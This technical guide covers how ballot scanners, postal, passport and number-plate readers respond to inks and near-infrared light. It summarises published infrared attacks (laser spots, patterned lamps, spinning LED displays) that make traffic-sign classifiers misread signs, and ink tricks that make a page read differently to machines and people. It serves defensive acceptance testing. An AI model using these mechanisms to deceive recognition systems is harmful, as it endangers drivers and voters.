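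A supplier may change a part after the first unit has been tested. The replacement may have the same model number and produce equally good pictures, yet respond more strongly in the near-infrared, as the sensor of Yokogawa and colleagues does. Detecting such a change requires a baseline, so the assessor keeps the first unit's raw images under each LED, its serial number and firmware version, and the photodiode readings. The assessor then repeats the LED check on samples from every delivery and after every repair. The photodiode readings show whether an LED has dimmed with age, which could also make the new reader's image weaker.

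## Checking readers of ballots, documents and number plates

Ballot scanners, postal sorters and passport readers light the page themselves, often with lamps that cover only a narrow band of wavelengths. The signal then depends almost entirely on how much light the paper and ink reflect in that band, which is why the red-lamp scanner misses red ink. Similarly, an ink that looks black to a person can leave almost no mark in an infrared reader's image.

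### Print contrast at the reader's wavelength

A US patent from the 1970s on colour printing for mail, *Substrate having colored indicia thereon for read-out by infrared scanning apparatus*, gives the measure that the US Postal Service applied to barcodes on envelopes. It is called the print contrast signal:

$$\mathrm{PCS} = \frac{R_w - R_b}{R_w}\times 100$$

Here $R_w$ is the percentage of light that the bare paper reflects and $R_b$ the percentage that the printed area reflects. The Postal Service required both the paper's reflectance and the PCS to be at least 50 per cent. Neither figure is much use unless the wavelength is specified. The table below uses invented reflectances for three inks, on paper that reflects 85 per cent at every wavelength.

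| Ink | 530 nm (green) | 650 nm (red) | 850 nm (near-infrared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, carbon pigment | reflects 5%, PCS 94% | reflects 5%, PCS 94% | reflects 5%, PCS 94% |
| Black, mixed dyes | reflects 5%, PCS 94% | reflects 5%, PCS 94% | reflects 75%, PCS 12% |
| Red dye | reflects 10%, PCS 88% | reflects 78%, PCS 8% | reflects 80%, PCS 6% |

The two black inks look alike to a person, but at 850 nm one leaves a strong mark and the other almost none. Carbon particles absorb light well into the infrared. Each dye absorbs only over a limited band, so a black ink made from dyes combines several to cover the visible band, and the mixture may absorb little beyond it.

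The patent reports a real measurement of the same kind for two blue inks. Its inventors made both to one standard blue and printed them on identical white paper that reflected 81 per cent at 850 nm. The ink coloured only with dyes reflected 73 per cent. In the other, an iron-based pigment called Milori blue replaced most of the dye, and the print reflected 27 per cent. By the formula, the contrasts are about 10 and 67 per cent (the patent gives 11 and 66), so only the ink with the iron pigment met the postal requirement. The inks' shared colour name is weaker evidence that they looked alike than a measured visual match would be.

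Businesses wanted such inks because barcodes had until then needed carbon black, which made them black or dull. The Postal Service's standard barcode scanner responded most strongly at 850 nm. A post office without one could use a character reader, which worked in visible light and responded most strongly at 530 nm. The character reader would have read a barcode printed in the table's dye-based black, but the standard scanner would have failed to read it. To work on both machines, an envelope needed a PCS of 50 per cent in both bands.

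### Ballot scanners that missed ordinary pens

Early ballot scanners had the same weakness, but voters rather than printers chose much of the ink. Stewart's *Device for optically reading marked ballots using infrared and red emitters*, a US patent filed in 1991, describes a scanner that lit the ballot with infrared from tungsten lamps. It had three light detectors in a row. The outer two followed columns of printed timing marks, which showed the position of each voting space, and the middle one followed the spaces where voters made their marks. The machine recorded a vote when the infrared light reaching all three detectors dropped at once. Stewart explains that most common pens use ink that does not absorb infrared, so election offices had to supply special ones.

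The size of the mark matters as well as the ink. If a mark covers a fraction $a$ of the small window that a detector views, the light from that window falls by

$$D = a \times \mathrm{PCS}$$

Suppose a scanner counts any drop of 30 per cent or more as a vote. The carbon ink in the table then has to cover about a third of the window, while the dye-based black cannot reach the threshold even if it fills the window. An ink with a PCS of 40 per cent, perhaps from a pen that is running out of carbon, has to cover three-quarters, so the scanner counts only neatly filled ovals. A mark near the threshold can count on one machine and not on another. *Systematic Measurement of Marginal Mark Types on Voting Ballots* (Bajcsy, Li-Baboud and Brady, 2015) lists unusual ink among the causes of such marginal marks and notes that no two sensors are identical.

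The results of a pre-election test in Iowa in 2001 roughly matched this arithmetic. *Blackhawk, IA 11/06/01 election 194F* (2001), an e-mail exchange on the scanner maker's support list, describes a county's test of infrared and visible-light versions of one scanner model. The visible-light machine read every test ballot correctly. The infrared machine, given the same ballots, showed some races as blank and others as undefined, and its results changed with the direction in which the ballot was inserted. The maker's staff blamed pens with too little carbon left in the ink, and explained that turning a ballot round puts its marks under different sensors. Nobody on the list measured the ink, but the staff's explanation is probably right, because the visible-light machine's correct readings rule out mistakes in filling in the ballots.

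The best-known cases come from Florida's 2000 presidential election. According to the Florida Senate (2001), 41 of the state's counties used optical scanners, and 15 of these counted ballots at a central office, where voters could not correct a ballot that the machine had failed to read. *Many Voters Simply Did It Wrong* (2001), a newspaper article on several news organisations' review of 175,010 uncounted ballots, reports that about 593 ballots were discarded because they were marked in red ink. The article attributes this to infrared readers, which could not detect the red marks.

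The 593 ballots are less than 2 per cent of the 31,775 uncounted optical-scan ballots. VentureBeat's 2020 account of scanner failures also cites the 31,775, but that total covers every kind of error, including stars, circles and votes for several candidates. The 593 ballots slightly outnumber the 537 votes that decided the state, but without a breakdown by candidate there is no way to tell who would have gained.

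The count of red-ink ballots probably leaves out other ink failures. Florida's voters were supposed to use blue ink or pencil, but blue ink does not always show up in the infrared, as the postal measurement shows. *Seminole voting-machine glitches hurt Gore most* (Damron, 2001) reports on 83 ballots from one Florida county that had clear marks for president but that the machines could not read. Some of the marks looked exactly like marks the machines had counted. Officials suspected ink of the right colour but the wrong brand, or pens from the voting booths that had lost carbon. They also mentioned humidity, and one of them thought the same ballots might go through the next day, so the cause is uncertain. The county cast 137,970 ballots, and of the 83 that could not be read, 48 were for Gore and 35 for Bush.

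In 2004, scanners in Napa County, California, failed to count some ballots marked with gel pens. According to VentureBeat, the manufacturer told officials that the machines were calibrated for carbon ink, not for the dyes in many gel pens. The fault was discovered only because California law requires a hand count of 1 per cent of ballots.

These accidents show that a scanner can miss marks people read easily, but not that anyone has used the gap to change an election. Someone who tried it with unsuitable pens would have to get the pens to the right voters and the ballots past any check for blanks, and people could still read the votes in a hand count. An election office should nevertheless guard its pens as carefully as its blank ballots, since the wrong pens have the same effect whether they were supplied by mistake or on purpose.

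### Red light for the voter, infrared for the form

Stewart's remedy was to use two kinds of light in one scanner. Infrared LEDs shine on the timing marks, which are printed in infrared-absorbing ink, and red LEDs shine on the space between them, where the voter writes. Voters can use most pens because nearly all inks except red ones absorb red light. A stray pen stroke across the timing marks does not interfere with the scan because the infrared detectors do not respond to it.

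Stewart's claim that this protection covers any stray mark is too broad, because pencil absorbs infrared and a pencil stroke among the timing marks would still register. The design also reads each part of the ballot in only one band, without comparing the two bands at the same spot. A red-ink vote is as faint to the red detector as it was to the old infrared one.

The Idaho Secretary of State's *Recommended and Approved Marking Devices by Product* (2006) shows both technologies in use together, with four entries for visible-light tabulators and three for infrared ones. Voters using the infrared machines had to mark their ballots with pencil or one approved felt-tip pen. The Optech IV-C, Stewart's main example, is listed as a visible-light model. The model number M-550 appears in both groups, so an assessor who looked up the approved pen by model number alone could pick the wrong one. The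 asset record for each scanner therefore needs to state its wavelength.

Form designers can print ballot ovals in ink that reflects red light as well as the paper does. The ovals then don't add to the dark area that a red-light scanner measures, so their outlines can be thick and easy for voters to see. Ricke (2001), in *State of Virginia Red Oval questions*, reports tests in which one orange ink on white paper was virtually invisible to the visible-light readers. He warned that coloured paper might cause problems, and he allowed only two named inks, without black or other pigment. Ink makers can produce the same colour from different ingredients, so a printer who changes supplier needs to repeat the test even if the new ovals look the same.

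### One page with two texts

An attacker can also use the inks in the first table to print text that a machine reads differently from a person. For example, they could print a 3 in carbon ink and add strokes in dye-based ink of the same black to turn it into an 8. A person would read 8, but at 850 nm the added strokes nearly disappear, so the machine would read 3. The strokes would pass an ordinary visual check, though someone with an infrared camera might notice them.

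Security printers use this effect to protect documents. Regula's *IR Metameric Inks*, a glossary entry by a maker of document-examination equipment, describes inks that look the same in visible light, though some absorb infrared and others reflect it. In its photographs of a Brunei passport from 2008, fragments of text stay dark under infrared and the background picture vanishes. A forger who copies the page with an ordinary colour printer reproduces only its visible appearance, so an officer with an infrared viewer can see the difference.

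Ordinary machine reading of passports also depends on ink that absorbs infrared. When states first agreed on machine-readable passports, some had rules against making citizens carry a document containing information about themselves that they could not read. According to Keesing Technologies' *The story of standardisation*, these rules excluded the magnetic stripe and left optical character recognition, which then needed a special typeface and characters that absorbed infrared light.

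The current standard is Doc 9303, *Machine Readable Travel Documents*, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Part 3 (2021) divides the data page into a visual inspection zone for people and a machine-readable zone with two or three lines of fixed-format text. According to Adaptive Recognition's *The Security of IDs*, the standard specifies B900, an infrared-absorbing ink, for both the personal data and the machine-readable zone. Adaptive Recognition sells document readers, so a designer should take the required wavelength and contrast from the standard's own sections on print specifications and machine reading.

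Much of the information in the machine-readable zone also appears in the visual zone, so a reader can compare the two. Check digits in the machine-readable zone also catch many reading errors. For the birth date 740812 in ICAO's specimen passport, the reader multiplies the six digits by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1 and adds the results to get 122. The last digit of that sum, 2, is the check digit. If a stain that absorbs infrared makes the reader take the 4 for a 9, the sum becomes 137 and the check fails. Check digits give little protection against a forger who alters the text, because the rule is public and the forger can print the matching digit.

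ICAO's *Machine Assisted Document Security Verification* (2011) notes that flatbed passport readers already captured images in several wavelength regions, which makes it possible to check the printing automatically as well as read the text. Part 2 of ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* describes covert features that only forensic examination or specialist equipment can confirm, and advises states to restrict knowledge of them to very few people.

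### Invisible ink in Scantegrity II

*Scantegrity II*, a voting scheme by Chaum, Carback and colleagues, uses invisible ink for a different purpose, to let voters check the machine's count. Every oval on the ballot has a random confirmation code printed inside it. The printer forms the letters from a dummy ink and fills the background with a reactive ink of the same faint colour, so nobody can read the code on an unmarked ballot. The voter's special pen contains a developer that darkens only the reactive ink, so pale letters stand out on a dark oval.

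The scanner detects the dark oval in the usual way without reading the code, and the scheme involves no infrared. Election officials use the scanned votes and a secret table to work out which codes the voters must have seen, then publish those codes on a website. A voter who wrote down a code can look it up under the ballot's number. If the scanner missed the mark, the code will be absent, and the voter can complain. The scheme would expose a failure like the one in Napa if enough voters checked.

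Voters might also invent complaints, but they would have to guess a code that was on the ballot. With five candidates and 8,000 possible codes, Chaum and colleagues calculate that each guess has a 4 in 7,999 chance of matching. If 1,000 voters guessed codes at random, they would produce about 0.5 matches on average, and the probability of five or more would be below 0.5 per cent. Five matches would therefore justify an investigation.

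The secrecy of the unmarked codes depends on how well the two inks match. The design only requires the inks to look the same to the eye, so anyone who adopts the scheme should photograph unmarked ovals with an infrared camera before the election. Someone who could read the codes in advance could demand that a voter come back with a particular one.

### Number plates

Many number-plate cameras carry infrared lamps so that they can read plates at night without dazzling drivers. Plates often have a retroreflective background, which returns light towards its source, and characters that stay dark at the camera's wavelength. As with paper, print contrast matters, and a cover or coating could look clear to people but absorb near-infrared.

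Light from the camera's lamp crosses such a cover twice. If the cover transmits a fraction $T$ each time, the camera receives $T^2$ of the light it would otherwise get. The background and the characters dim by the same factor, so the contrast stays the same until something else adds light. If the cover's own surface reflects a percentage $G$ of the lamp's light back into the lens, the contrast becomes

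$$\mathrm{PCS}_{\text{cover}} = \frac{T^2 (R_w - R_b)}{T^2 R_w + G}\times 100$$

In an invented example that treats the plate like ordinary paper, the background returns 80 per cent of the infrared and the characters return 5 per cent, giving a contrast of 94 per cent. A cover that transmits half the infrared, with $G$ at 5 per cent, reduces the contrast to 75 per cent, which is still a strong mark by the postal standard. A cover that looks clear to people and absorbs some infrared therefore does not necessarily make a plate unreadable.

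To find out whether a particular product works, testers have to go beyond optics and run the same plates past the installed camera with and without the cover, at normal distances, angles and speeds. They have to count correct readings, wrong readings and failures to read separately, because a plate that the software cannot read may go to a human reviewer, but a wrong reading can lead to a fine for another driver. A seller's photograph of a blank plate provides none of these counts, and it may have been taken at a different wavelength or exposure from those the camera uses.

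### The acceptance check

Before accepting a reader, the assessor should compare its image with what a person sees, over the inks and papers it will meet. The set should include:

- every pen the organisation supplies, both new and nearly empty;
- pens people bring themselves, such as ballpoints, gel pens and red pens, as well as pencils;
- each paper stock, including coloured paper;
- the form's own printed lines and text.

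The Iowa support staff recommended a Sharpie for testing. A strong marker helps tell a faulty sensor from a weak pen, but a scanner that passes with a Sharpie may still miss marks made with the pens in the booths.

For each sheet, the assessor saves the image the reader makes with its own lamp and a colour photograph taken under white light through an infrared-cut filter. The reader will miss any mark that appears only in the photograph, while marks that appear only in the reader's image could carry text that people cannot see. Where both images show a mark, the assessor calculates its PCS in the reader's image and compares the drop with the threshold for a valid mark. Jones's advice on regulating ballot scanners would require vendors to document what their machines count as a vote. If the reader produces no image, the assessor can test it with marks of increasing size in each ink and note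 the smallest it accepts.

The sheets should go through in every orientation the reader allows and on several machines. If the reader misses none of $n$ marks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95 per cent confidence. A test of 100 marks with no misses therefore rules out only rates above about 3 per cent, whereas the unreadable ballots in the Florida county were 0.06 per cent of those cast. Ruling out a rate that low would take about 5,000 marks with no misses, in a representative mix of inks. Measuring the contrast of each ink is quicker, because a few marks are enough to reveal a weak ink.

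No acceptance test covers every pen a voter might bring, so the organisation also has to keep a record that people can read. For ballots, this is the paper itself. A stored scan is a poor replacement because it contains only what the scanner recorded. Bajcsy and colleagues had people classify marks from scanned images, but this method cannot recover a mark made in ink the scanner did not detect. For number plates and travel documents, the record can be a visible-light colour image stored alongside the infrared one.

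Somebody then has to check the record regularly. Jones recommends a routine hand count of one race in one precinct, and recounts on a different machine. A second machine with the same infrared sensor would probably miss the same ink, so a recount is more informative when the second machine uses a different band. Small audits can miss rare faults. If a county with 83 unreadable ballots hand-counted a random 1 per cent of all its ballots, it would have about a 57 per cent chance ($1 - 0.99^{83}$) of finding at least one of the 83.

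## Testing recognition under near-infrared light

A response curve shows whether a reader records near-infrared light, but not whether that light changes the reader's output. The most detailed recognition tests so far use traffic signs and cameras without infrared-cut filters. An assessor can apply the same method to any reader that passes a colour image to a classifier.

### How infrared light becomes a magenta patch

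When someone shines near-infrared light on part of a sign, the camera's red, green and blue pixels all record some of the reflection, so the image shows extra red, green and blue there. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting colour as usually purple or magenta and sometimes orange, depending on how much infrared each colour filter passes.

White balance can add to the tint. In the earlier white-card example, the camera multiplied red by 2.0 and blue by 1.67 and left green unchanged. Suppose an infrared lamp lights only a small patch of the scene and adds 50 to each raw value there. The camera sets its white balance from the whole scene, so the multipliers hardly change. In the finished picture, the patch gains 100 in red, 50 in green and 83 in blue, which makes it look magenta.

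The colour therefore depends on the camera as well as the light. Sato and colleagues photographed infrared laser spots with four cameras and got different colours. With one automotive camera, the spot was purple in dim light and orange in bright light, so a tester who looks only for magenta could overlook it.

A visible-light projector can give each part of a sign its own colour, but an infrared lamp of one wavelength adds red, green and blue to the camera's image in nearly fixed proportions. The attacker can choose where the light falls and how bright it is, but has little control over its colour, although changing the wavelength shifts the hue somewhat. Infrared can only add light, so the dark parts of a pattern are the places the lamp does not reach.

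Kühr and colleagues tested how much colour matters by building a visible-light version of their spinning display. In front of a stop sign, blue, cyan and magenta discs caused a misclassification in every frame at distances from 5 to 20 metres. Red discs had no effect at 5 metres, and yellow discs never caused misclassification in more than 60 per cent of frames. Their camera records infrared as magenta, one of the effective colours. The infrared disc might be less effective on a camera that records infrared as orange.

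### Earlier attacks on faces and vehicle cameras

Zhou and colleagues attacked face recognition with infrared light in *Invisible Mask* (2018). As Sato and colleagues describe it, the attacker wore a hat with several infrared emitters inside and evaded recognition by a surveillance camera. The method works only at short range.

In *I Can See the Light*, Wang and colleagues (2021) aimed infrared LEDs directly at a vehicle's camera. The light made the camera record objects that were not there, could change the apparent colour of traffic lights, and caused errors in the software that maps the surroundings and tracks the car's position. According to Sato and colleagues, the attack needed 30 watts at 12 metres, and the attacker had to keep the light aimed at the camera while the car moved.

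Later studies put the light on or in front of the sign instead. The sign stays still, so the attacker does not have to follow the car.

### Three ways to put infrared on a sign

Sato and colleagues projected a single round laser spot onto real aluminium stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They first simulated spots of different sizes, powers and positions to find one that lowered the model's confidence in the correct label, then reproduced it on the sign. A trial counted as a success if the model gave any wrong label or missed the sign. In a room lit at 100 lux, with the laser and camera 3 metres from the sign, the attack succeeded in every trial for all eight combinations of sign and model.

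However, the attacker could not reliably choose which wrong label the model would give. In night drives past a speed-limit sign, one model misread every frame, but never as the label the simulation predicted.

In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) tried to make a classifier give a sign a label they had chosen. They shone an infrared lamp through a film that blocked some of the light, leaving a pattern of lit and unlit squares on the sign. A computer search tried patterns on a classifier and kept the changes that moved its output towards the chosen label. Squares allow many more patterns than one round spot, and the researchers could make a classifier classify a 100 km/h speed limit sign as 30 km/h.

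Kühr and colleagues placed their display in front of the sign, with its LEDs facing the approaching camera. The spinning bar drew either a full disc or two opposite sectors. The team tested 12 models on a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign, and measured the share of frames with any wrong label in 30-second videos.

| | Laser spot | Patterned lamp | Spinning display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 780 nm, with further tests at 830 and 980 nm | 808 nm, with first tests at 850 nm | 860 nm |
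| What counts as success | Any wrong label, or a missed sign | The chosen wrong label in three tasks, any wrong label in one, a missed sign in one | Any wrong label |
| Unit in stationary tests | Repeated trials | Ten patterns per task | Frames of a video |
| Ambient light in physical tests | 50 to 982 lux | About 1,000 lux | Indoor daytime light, and headlights at night |
| Fastest drive | 13 km/h | 30 km/h | 10 km/h |

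Because of these differences, the success rates are not directly comparable. A rate of 90 per cent for the patterned lamp in a stationary test means nine patterns out of ten worked. For the spinning display, it means nine-tenths of the frames in one video were given wrong labels, perhaps several different ones. Ten patterns are also a small sample, so even if all ten work, the true success rate could be as low as 74 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

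### Predicting the recorded image

To search for a pattern on a computer, Zimmer and colleagues needed to predict how the lit parts of a sign would look to the camera. They used the model

$$\mathrm{IR}_c = \mathrm{VIS}_c + \rho_c \times \mathrm{VIS}_r$$

where $\mathrm{VIS}_c$ is the value of colour channel $c$ under ambient light alone, $\mathrm{VIS}_r$ is the value of the red channel at the same pixel, and $\mathrm{IR}_c$ is the predicted value with the infrared lamp on. The factor $\rho_c$ sets how strongly the lamp affects each channel. The researchers estimated it from pairs of photographs taken with the lamp on and off:

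$$\rho_c = \frac{\mathrm{IR}_c - \mathrm{VIS}_c}{\mathrm{VIS}_r}$$

A colour photograph does not record how well a surface reflects near-infrared, so every equation uses the red channel, the neighbouring band, as a rough substitute. The table below applies the model to three surfaces with invented factors of 0.4 for red, 0.2 for green and 0.3 for blue.

| Surface | Red, green, blue without infrared | Red, green, blue with infrared |
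|---|---|---|
| White background | 180, 180, 180 | 252, 216, 234 |
| Red border | 150, 30, 40 | 210, 60, 85 |
| Carbon-black digit | 20, 20, 20 | 28, 24, 26 |

The white background turns pink and the red border becomes lighter, while the black digit hardly changes. The dye-based black ink described earlier reflects little red light but 75 per cent of near-infrared at 850 nm. If the digit were printed in that ink, the formula would predict a nearly black digit, but an unfiltered camera would record a bright one. A designer who simulates an attack on printed labels should therefore measure $\rho_c$ on each ink and material.

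The factor also depends on ambient light, because the camera shortens its exposure in brighter surroundings. If the lamp stays the same and the camera keeps the overall brightness constant, doubling the ambient light should roughly halve $\rho_c$. Zimmer and colleagues fitted a curve for each channel to measurements between 100 and 6,000 lux.

A test of the model used 100 photographs of signs, half taken with infrared light. The attack succeeded on all the real infrared images and on 88 to 94 per cent of the simulated ones. On this small set, the simulation slightly underestimated the attack's success rate.

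### Ambient light

Zimmer and colleagues used the model to simulate ambient light from 10 to 5,000 lux. The table gives the share of images of German signs on which the attack succeeded.

| Simulated ambient light | Speed limit read as 20 km/h | Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | Any sign read as any other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96.1% | 76.4% | 95.1% |
| 1,000 lux | 95.6% | 73.4% | 94.9% |
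| 2,000 lux | 92.5% | 69.2% | 93.6% |
| 3,000 lux | 81.4% | 57.2% | 89.0% |
| 4,000 lux | 41.1% | 15.1% | 67.9% |

Ambient light made little difference up to 2,000 lux, but by 4,000 lux the attacks that had to produce a particular label succeeded less than half as often. Finding a pattern also became harder. To hide signs from one detector, the attacker had to submit about 5 images to it on average at 10 lux, but nearly 600 at 5,000 lux.

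These results are simulated, and the physical tests stopped at much lower light levels. The lamp produced clearly visible patterns in the camera's image up to about 1,100 lux, while a weaker one worked only up to 300. Daylight under an overcast sky can easily exceed 5,000 lux. The shape of the simulated decline is plausible, but 4,000 lux is not a measured limit for a real sign.

In the laser experiments, the limit depended on the sign. A spot that Sato and colleagues had optimised at 100 lux kept working on the stop sign up to 230 lux, but its success rate fell sharply above that level. On the speed-limit sign, the attack succeeded in every trial up to 300 lux, the brightest level in that test. The researchers suggest the signs differed because the spot contrasts more with a white sign than with a red one.

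Outdoors, they adjusted the laser to the ambient light and succeeded in every stationary trial, at night in 120 lux and by day in 982 lux. The daytime attack needed a laser closer to the sign and usually more power. The extra power is uncertain because the main text gives powers of up to 226 milliwatts, while the appendix on laser safety gives a maximum of 115 milliwatts. For safety reasons, they did not test in strong sunshine, where they expect an attack would need more than 500 milliwatts.

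The spinning display works only in fairly low light because, as noted earlier, the exposure has to last at least one rotation:

$$t_{\mathrm{exp}} \ge \frac{1}{f_{\mathrm{rot}}}$$

where $t_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the exposure time and $f_{\mathrm{rot}}$ is the number of rotations per second. For an exposure of 1/30 second, the bar has to turn at least 30 times a second. For a daylight exposure of 1/1,000 second, it would need 1,000 rotations a second, which is far beyond a practical motor with a bar attached.

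Darkness made the display more effective at close range. With the speed-limit sign at 5 metres and a full disc, the error rate of the classifier ResNet-50 rose from 3 per cent in the indoor daytime test to 100 per cent at night. The error rate of a second classifier, ConvNeXt small, rose from 4 to 88 per cent. The exception was ConvNeXt small with the two-sector pattern on a stop sign, where the night-time error rate was below 8 per cent at 15 and 20 metres. Kühr and colleagues attribute this to exposures too short for the pattern. Cameras normally lengthen their exposure at night, so a tester should log the exposure time of every run to check such explanations.

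### Distance and viewing angle

The distance at which an attack works varies widely between models. The following table shows the share of frames in which each model misclassified a stop sign behind a full disc 30 centimetres across. The first four models are classifiers trained on German traffic signs. YOLO11 and Faster R-CNN are detectors, which also locate objects in the picture, and were trained on general photographs.

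| Model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base | 0% | 0% | 0.03% | 13% |
| YOLO11 | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most models recovered as the camera came closer. The disc covers the same share of the sign at every distance, but the lettering takes up more pixels close up, which probably helps the model. A correct answer at 5 metres may still come too late, because a car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.36 seconds.

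ConvNeXt base and Faster R-CNN mostly resisted the attack, but each failed completely under some conditions. ConvNeXt base misread the 30 km/h sign in every frame at 10 metres. Faster R-CNN failed in every frame at 20 metres when the display showed two sectors instead of a disc. A model that passes with one sign and one pattern therefore needs testing with other signs and patterns.

Smaller displays worked too, although less well at close range. With a 10-centimetre disc in front of the speed-limit sign, ResNet-50 made no errors at 5 metres but misread every frame at 10 metres and beyond.

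Viewing angle matters particularly for lasers, because laser light scattered by a slightly rough surface interferes with itself and produces speckle, a grainy pattern that changes with the viewer's position. Sato and colleagues tested 14 camera positions and found that moving the camera sideways affected the attack more than moving it closer or farther away. With the camera 1.5 metres to the side, one model read the stop sign correctly from every distance, while another misread it at every distance where the sign was in view. Against an older detector, YOLOv3, the laser spot worked in every trial at 6 metres, the distance at which the researchers had optimised it, but never at 4, 5 or 7 metres.

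Zimmer and colleagues varied the angle, distance, brightness and alignment in their search so that the pattern would not depend on one camera position. In indoor tests from 4 to 9 metres, the average success rate was over 90 per cent in almost all configurations. It fell at some angles, either because the sign reflected less infrared towards the camera or because the lamp's own reflection became too prominent. Nine of the ten patterns tested with a second camera worked.

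### Moving cars

Driving tests show how long an error lasts as the car approaches. Zimmer and colleagues started 30 metres from the sign and drove past it at 10 and 30 km/h. The table gives stationary results as shares of ten patterns and driving results as shares of video frames.

| Task | Indoors | Outdoors | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit read as a chosen lower one | 100% | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
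| Speed limit read as a chosen higher one | 100% | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Stop sign read as a chosen speed limit | 100% | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Sign read as any other sign | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Sign missed by the detector | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

The rates range from 79.8 to 99.4 per cent. At the highest rate, all but one of 163 frames had the chosen wrong label. The detector missed the sign in more frames at 30 km/h than at 10 km/h, so higher speed did not always help the optical reader. Zimmer and colleagues attribute these fluctuations to small differences in the driving path and to tests that lasted several hours, so a difference of a few percentage points between two conditions means little.

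The laser attack of Sato and colleagues caused errors in 80 to 100 per cent of frames at speeds of 5 to 13 km/h, starting 12 metres from the sign. Kühr and colleagues drove towards a speed-limit sign five times at up to 10 km/h in an indoor car park, with a 15-centimetre display. ConvNeXt base misread between 23 and 60 per cent of the frames in each run, and ResNeXt-101 misread between 74 and 98 per cent, so a single drive is weak evidence about any model.

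No team tested above 30 km/h. At higher speeds the image may blur more and the car has less time to correct an early mistake, so these results cannot safely be extended to ordinary road speeds.

### Checking that the light caused the error

A classifier may misread a sign because, for example, the equipment around it covers part of the lettering or the model is unreliable at that distance even without an attack. Each study included controls for some of these possible causes.

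Zimmer and colleagues lit the sign with unpatterned infrared light, and the classifier still identified it correctly. Extra light and a change of colour across the sign were not enough to cause the errors, so the pattern must have contributed. This result applies only to their lamp and model. A plain disc from the spinning display, which covers only part of the sign, did fool many classifiers.

Kühr and colleagues also tested the models with the bar spinning and its LEDs off. In the tests with the 30-centimetre display, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt small, both trained on German signs, classified every image correctly under this condition. This rules out the bar and its mounting as the cause of the errors these two models made with the LEDs on. Some other models made mistakes even with the LEDs off. A version of ResNet-50 trained on general photographs misread some stop signs at 15 and 20 metres,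 so its 100 per cent error rate at those distances with the LEDs on is weaker evidence that the light caused the errors.

They also put the display in a bad place, partly over the letter S of the stop sign and outside the area they had recommended based on their simulation. The results with a full disc were as follows.

| Model and placement | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, recommended place | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
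| ResNet-50, bad place | 1% | 5% | 86% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small, recommended place | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small, bad place | 0% | 0% | 1% | 63% |

The display's placement greatly affected recognition when the camera was close to the sign, but much less at 20 metres. A carelessly placed display could still cause a misreading at that distance, although the reader would probably identify the sign correctly as the car approached.

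Sato and colleagues compared their optimised laser spot with randomly placed spots. Random spots succeeded in 0 to 20 per cent of trials on the stop sign and 10 to 100 per cent on the speed-limit sign. The detector that failed in every random trial on the speed-limit sign was also poor at recognising ordinary signs, with an average precision of 18 out of 100. A high error rate under attack is weaker evidence of the attack's effect when the model also makes many errors without it.

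### Whether people could see the attack

The three sign studies all describe their light as invisible, but this is based on its wavelength, and none reports a test with human observers. The later papers that summarise the work of Zhou and Wang mention no such test in that work either.

For the laser spot, the inference seems reasonable under the conditions tested. At 780 nm, the eye's standard daylight sensitivity is about 15 millionths of its peak. If 45 milliwatts spreads evenly over a circle 23 centimetres across, as in one of the night tests, the spot adds about 0.01 lux of visible illumination. The surroundings were at about 120 lux, about ten thousand times as much, so nobody would notice the spot on the sign. On an unlit road without moonlight, the same spot might appear as a dim red glow.

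Someone looking towards the light source is more likely to notice it than someone looking at the sign. Zeng and colleagues saw a red glow from LEDs at 850 and 880 nm in their darkroom, so LEDs at 860 nm would probably glow there too. The spinning display points its LEDs at approaching drivers and works best in low light, when such a glow is easiest to see. Drivers or pedestrians could also notice the bar or its motor. Kühr and colleagues say the spinning bar appears transparent, but they support this with photographs rather than observer trials.

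A simple observer test can help show whether people can see the source. An assistant switches the source on or off in random order, and observers who do not know the order say each time whether it is on. In 100 independent trials, guessing would give 50 correct answers on average and 59 or more less than 5 per cent of the time, so a score of at least 59 suggests that people can detect the light. The observers should view the sign and the source from the positions of a driver and a pedestrian, in the darkest conditions in which the reader operates, after their eyes have adapted. LED sources need an eye-safety check first. Lasers are unsuitable unless a laser-safety specialist approves the exposure, because an invisible beam does not make people blink or look away.

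### A test plan for an installed reader

The assessor uses the reader's measured response curve to select wavelengths that the reader records but people barely see. For a camera without a filter, 780, 850 and 940 nm cover a useful range. If the curve shows a narrow leak, the assessor also tests at that wavelength. The laser study is a poor guide to how much power different wavelengths need relative to each other. Sato and colleagues report that shorter wavelengths needed less power on the stop sign, but they give the power as 37 milliwatts at 830 nm and only 17 milliwatts at 980 nm.

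The assessor should state the source's strength as power per area at the object's surface rather than as the lamp's wattage, because the light that reaches the sign also depends on the lamp's efficiency, beam width and distance. If the stated powers reached the sign, the outdoor laser spots delivered roughly 1 to 3 watts per square metre. Full sunlight delivers a few hundred watts per square metre between 700 and 1,000 nm, which helps explain why the attacks weaken by day. The assessor can raise the strength in steps until the answer changes or the test reaches the strongest source the designer assumes. The level at which the first error occurs is more useful than a success rate at one arbitrary strength.

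Testers should record the type of ambient light as well as its level. White LEDs emit almost no near-infrared, while the sun and tungsten lamps emit a great deal, so 1,000 lux indoors and 1,000 lux outdoors can give different results. Zimmer and colleagues tested at about 1,000 lux in both places, and their success rate in two tasks was lower outdoors. The tests should run from the darkest working conditions up to a level at which the strongest assumed source no longer changes the result. If a reader has a day and a night mode, testers should run the full set of tests in both.

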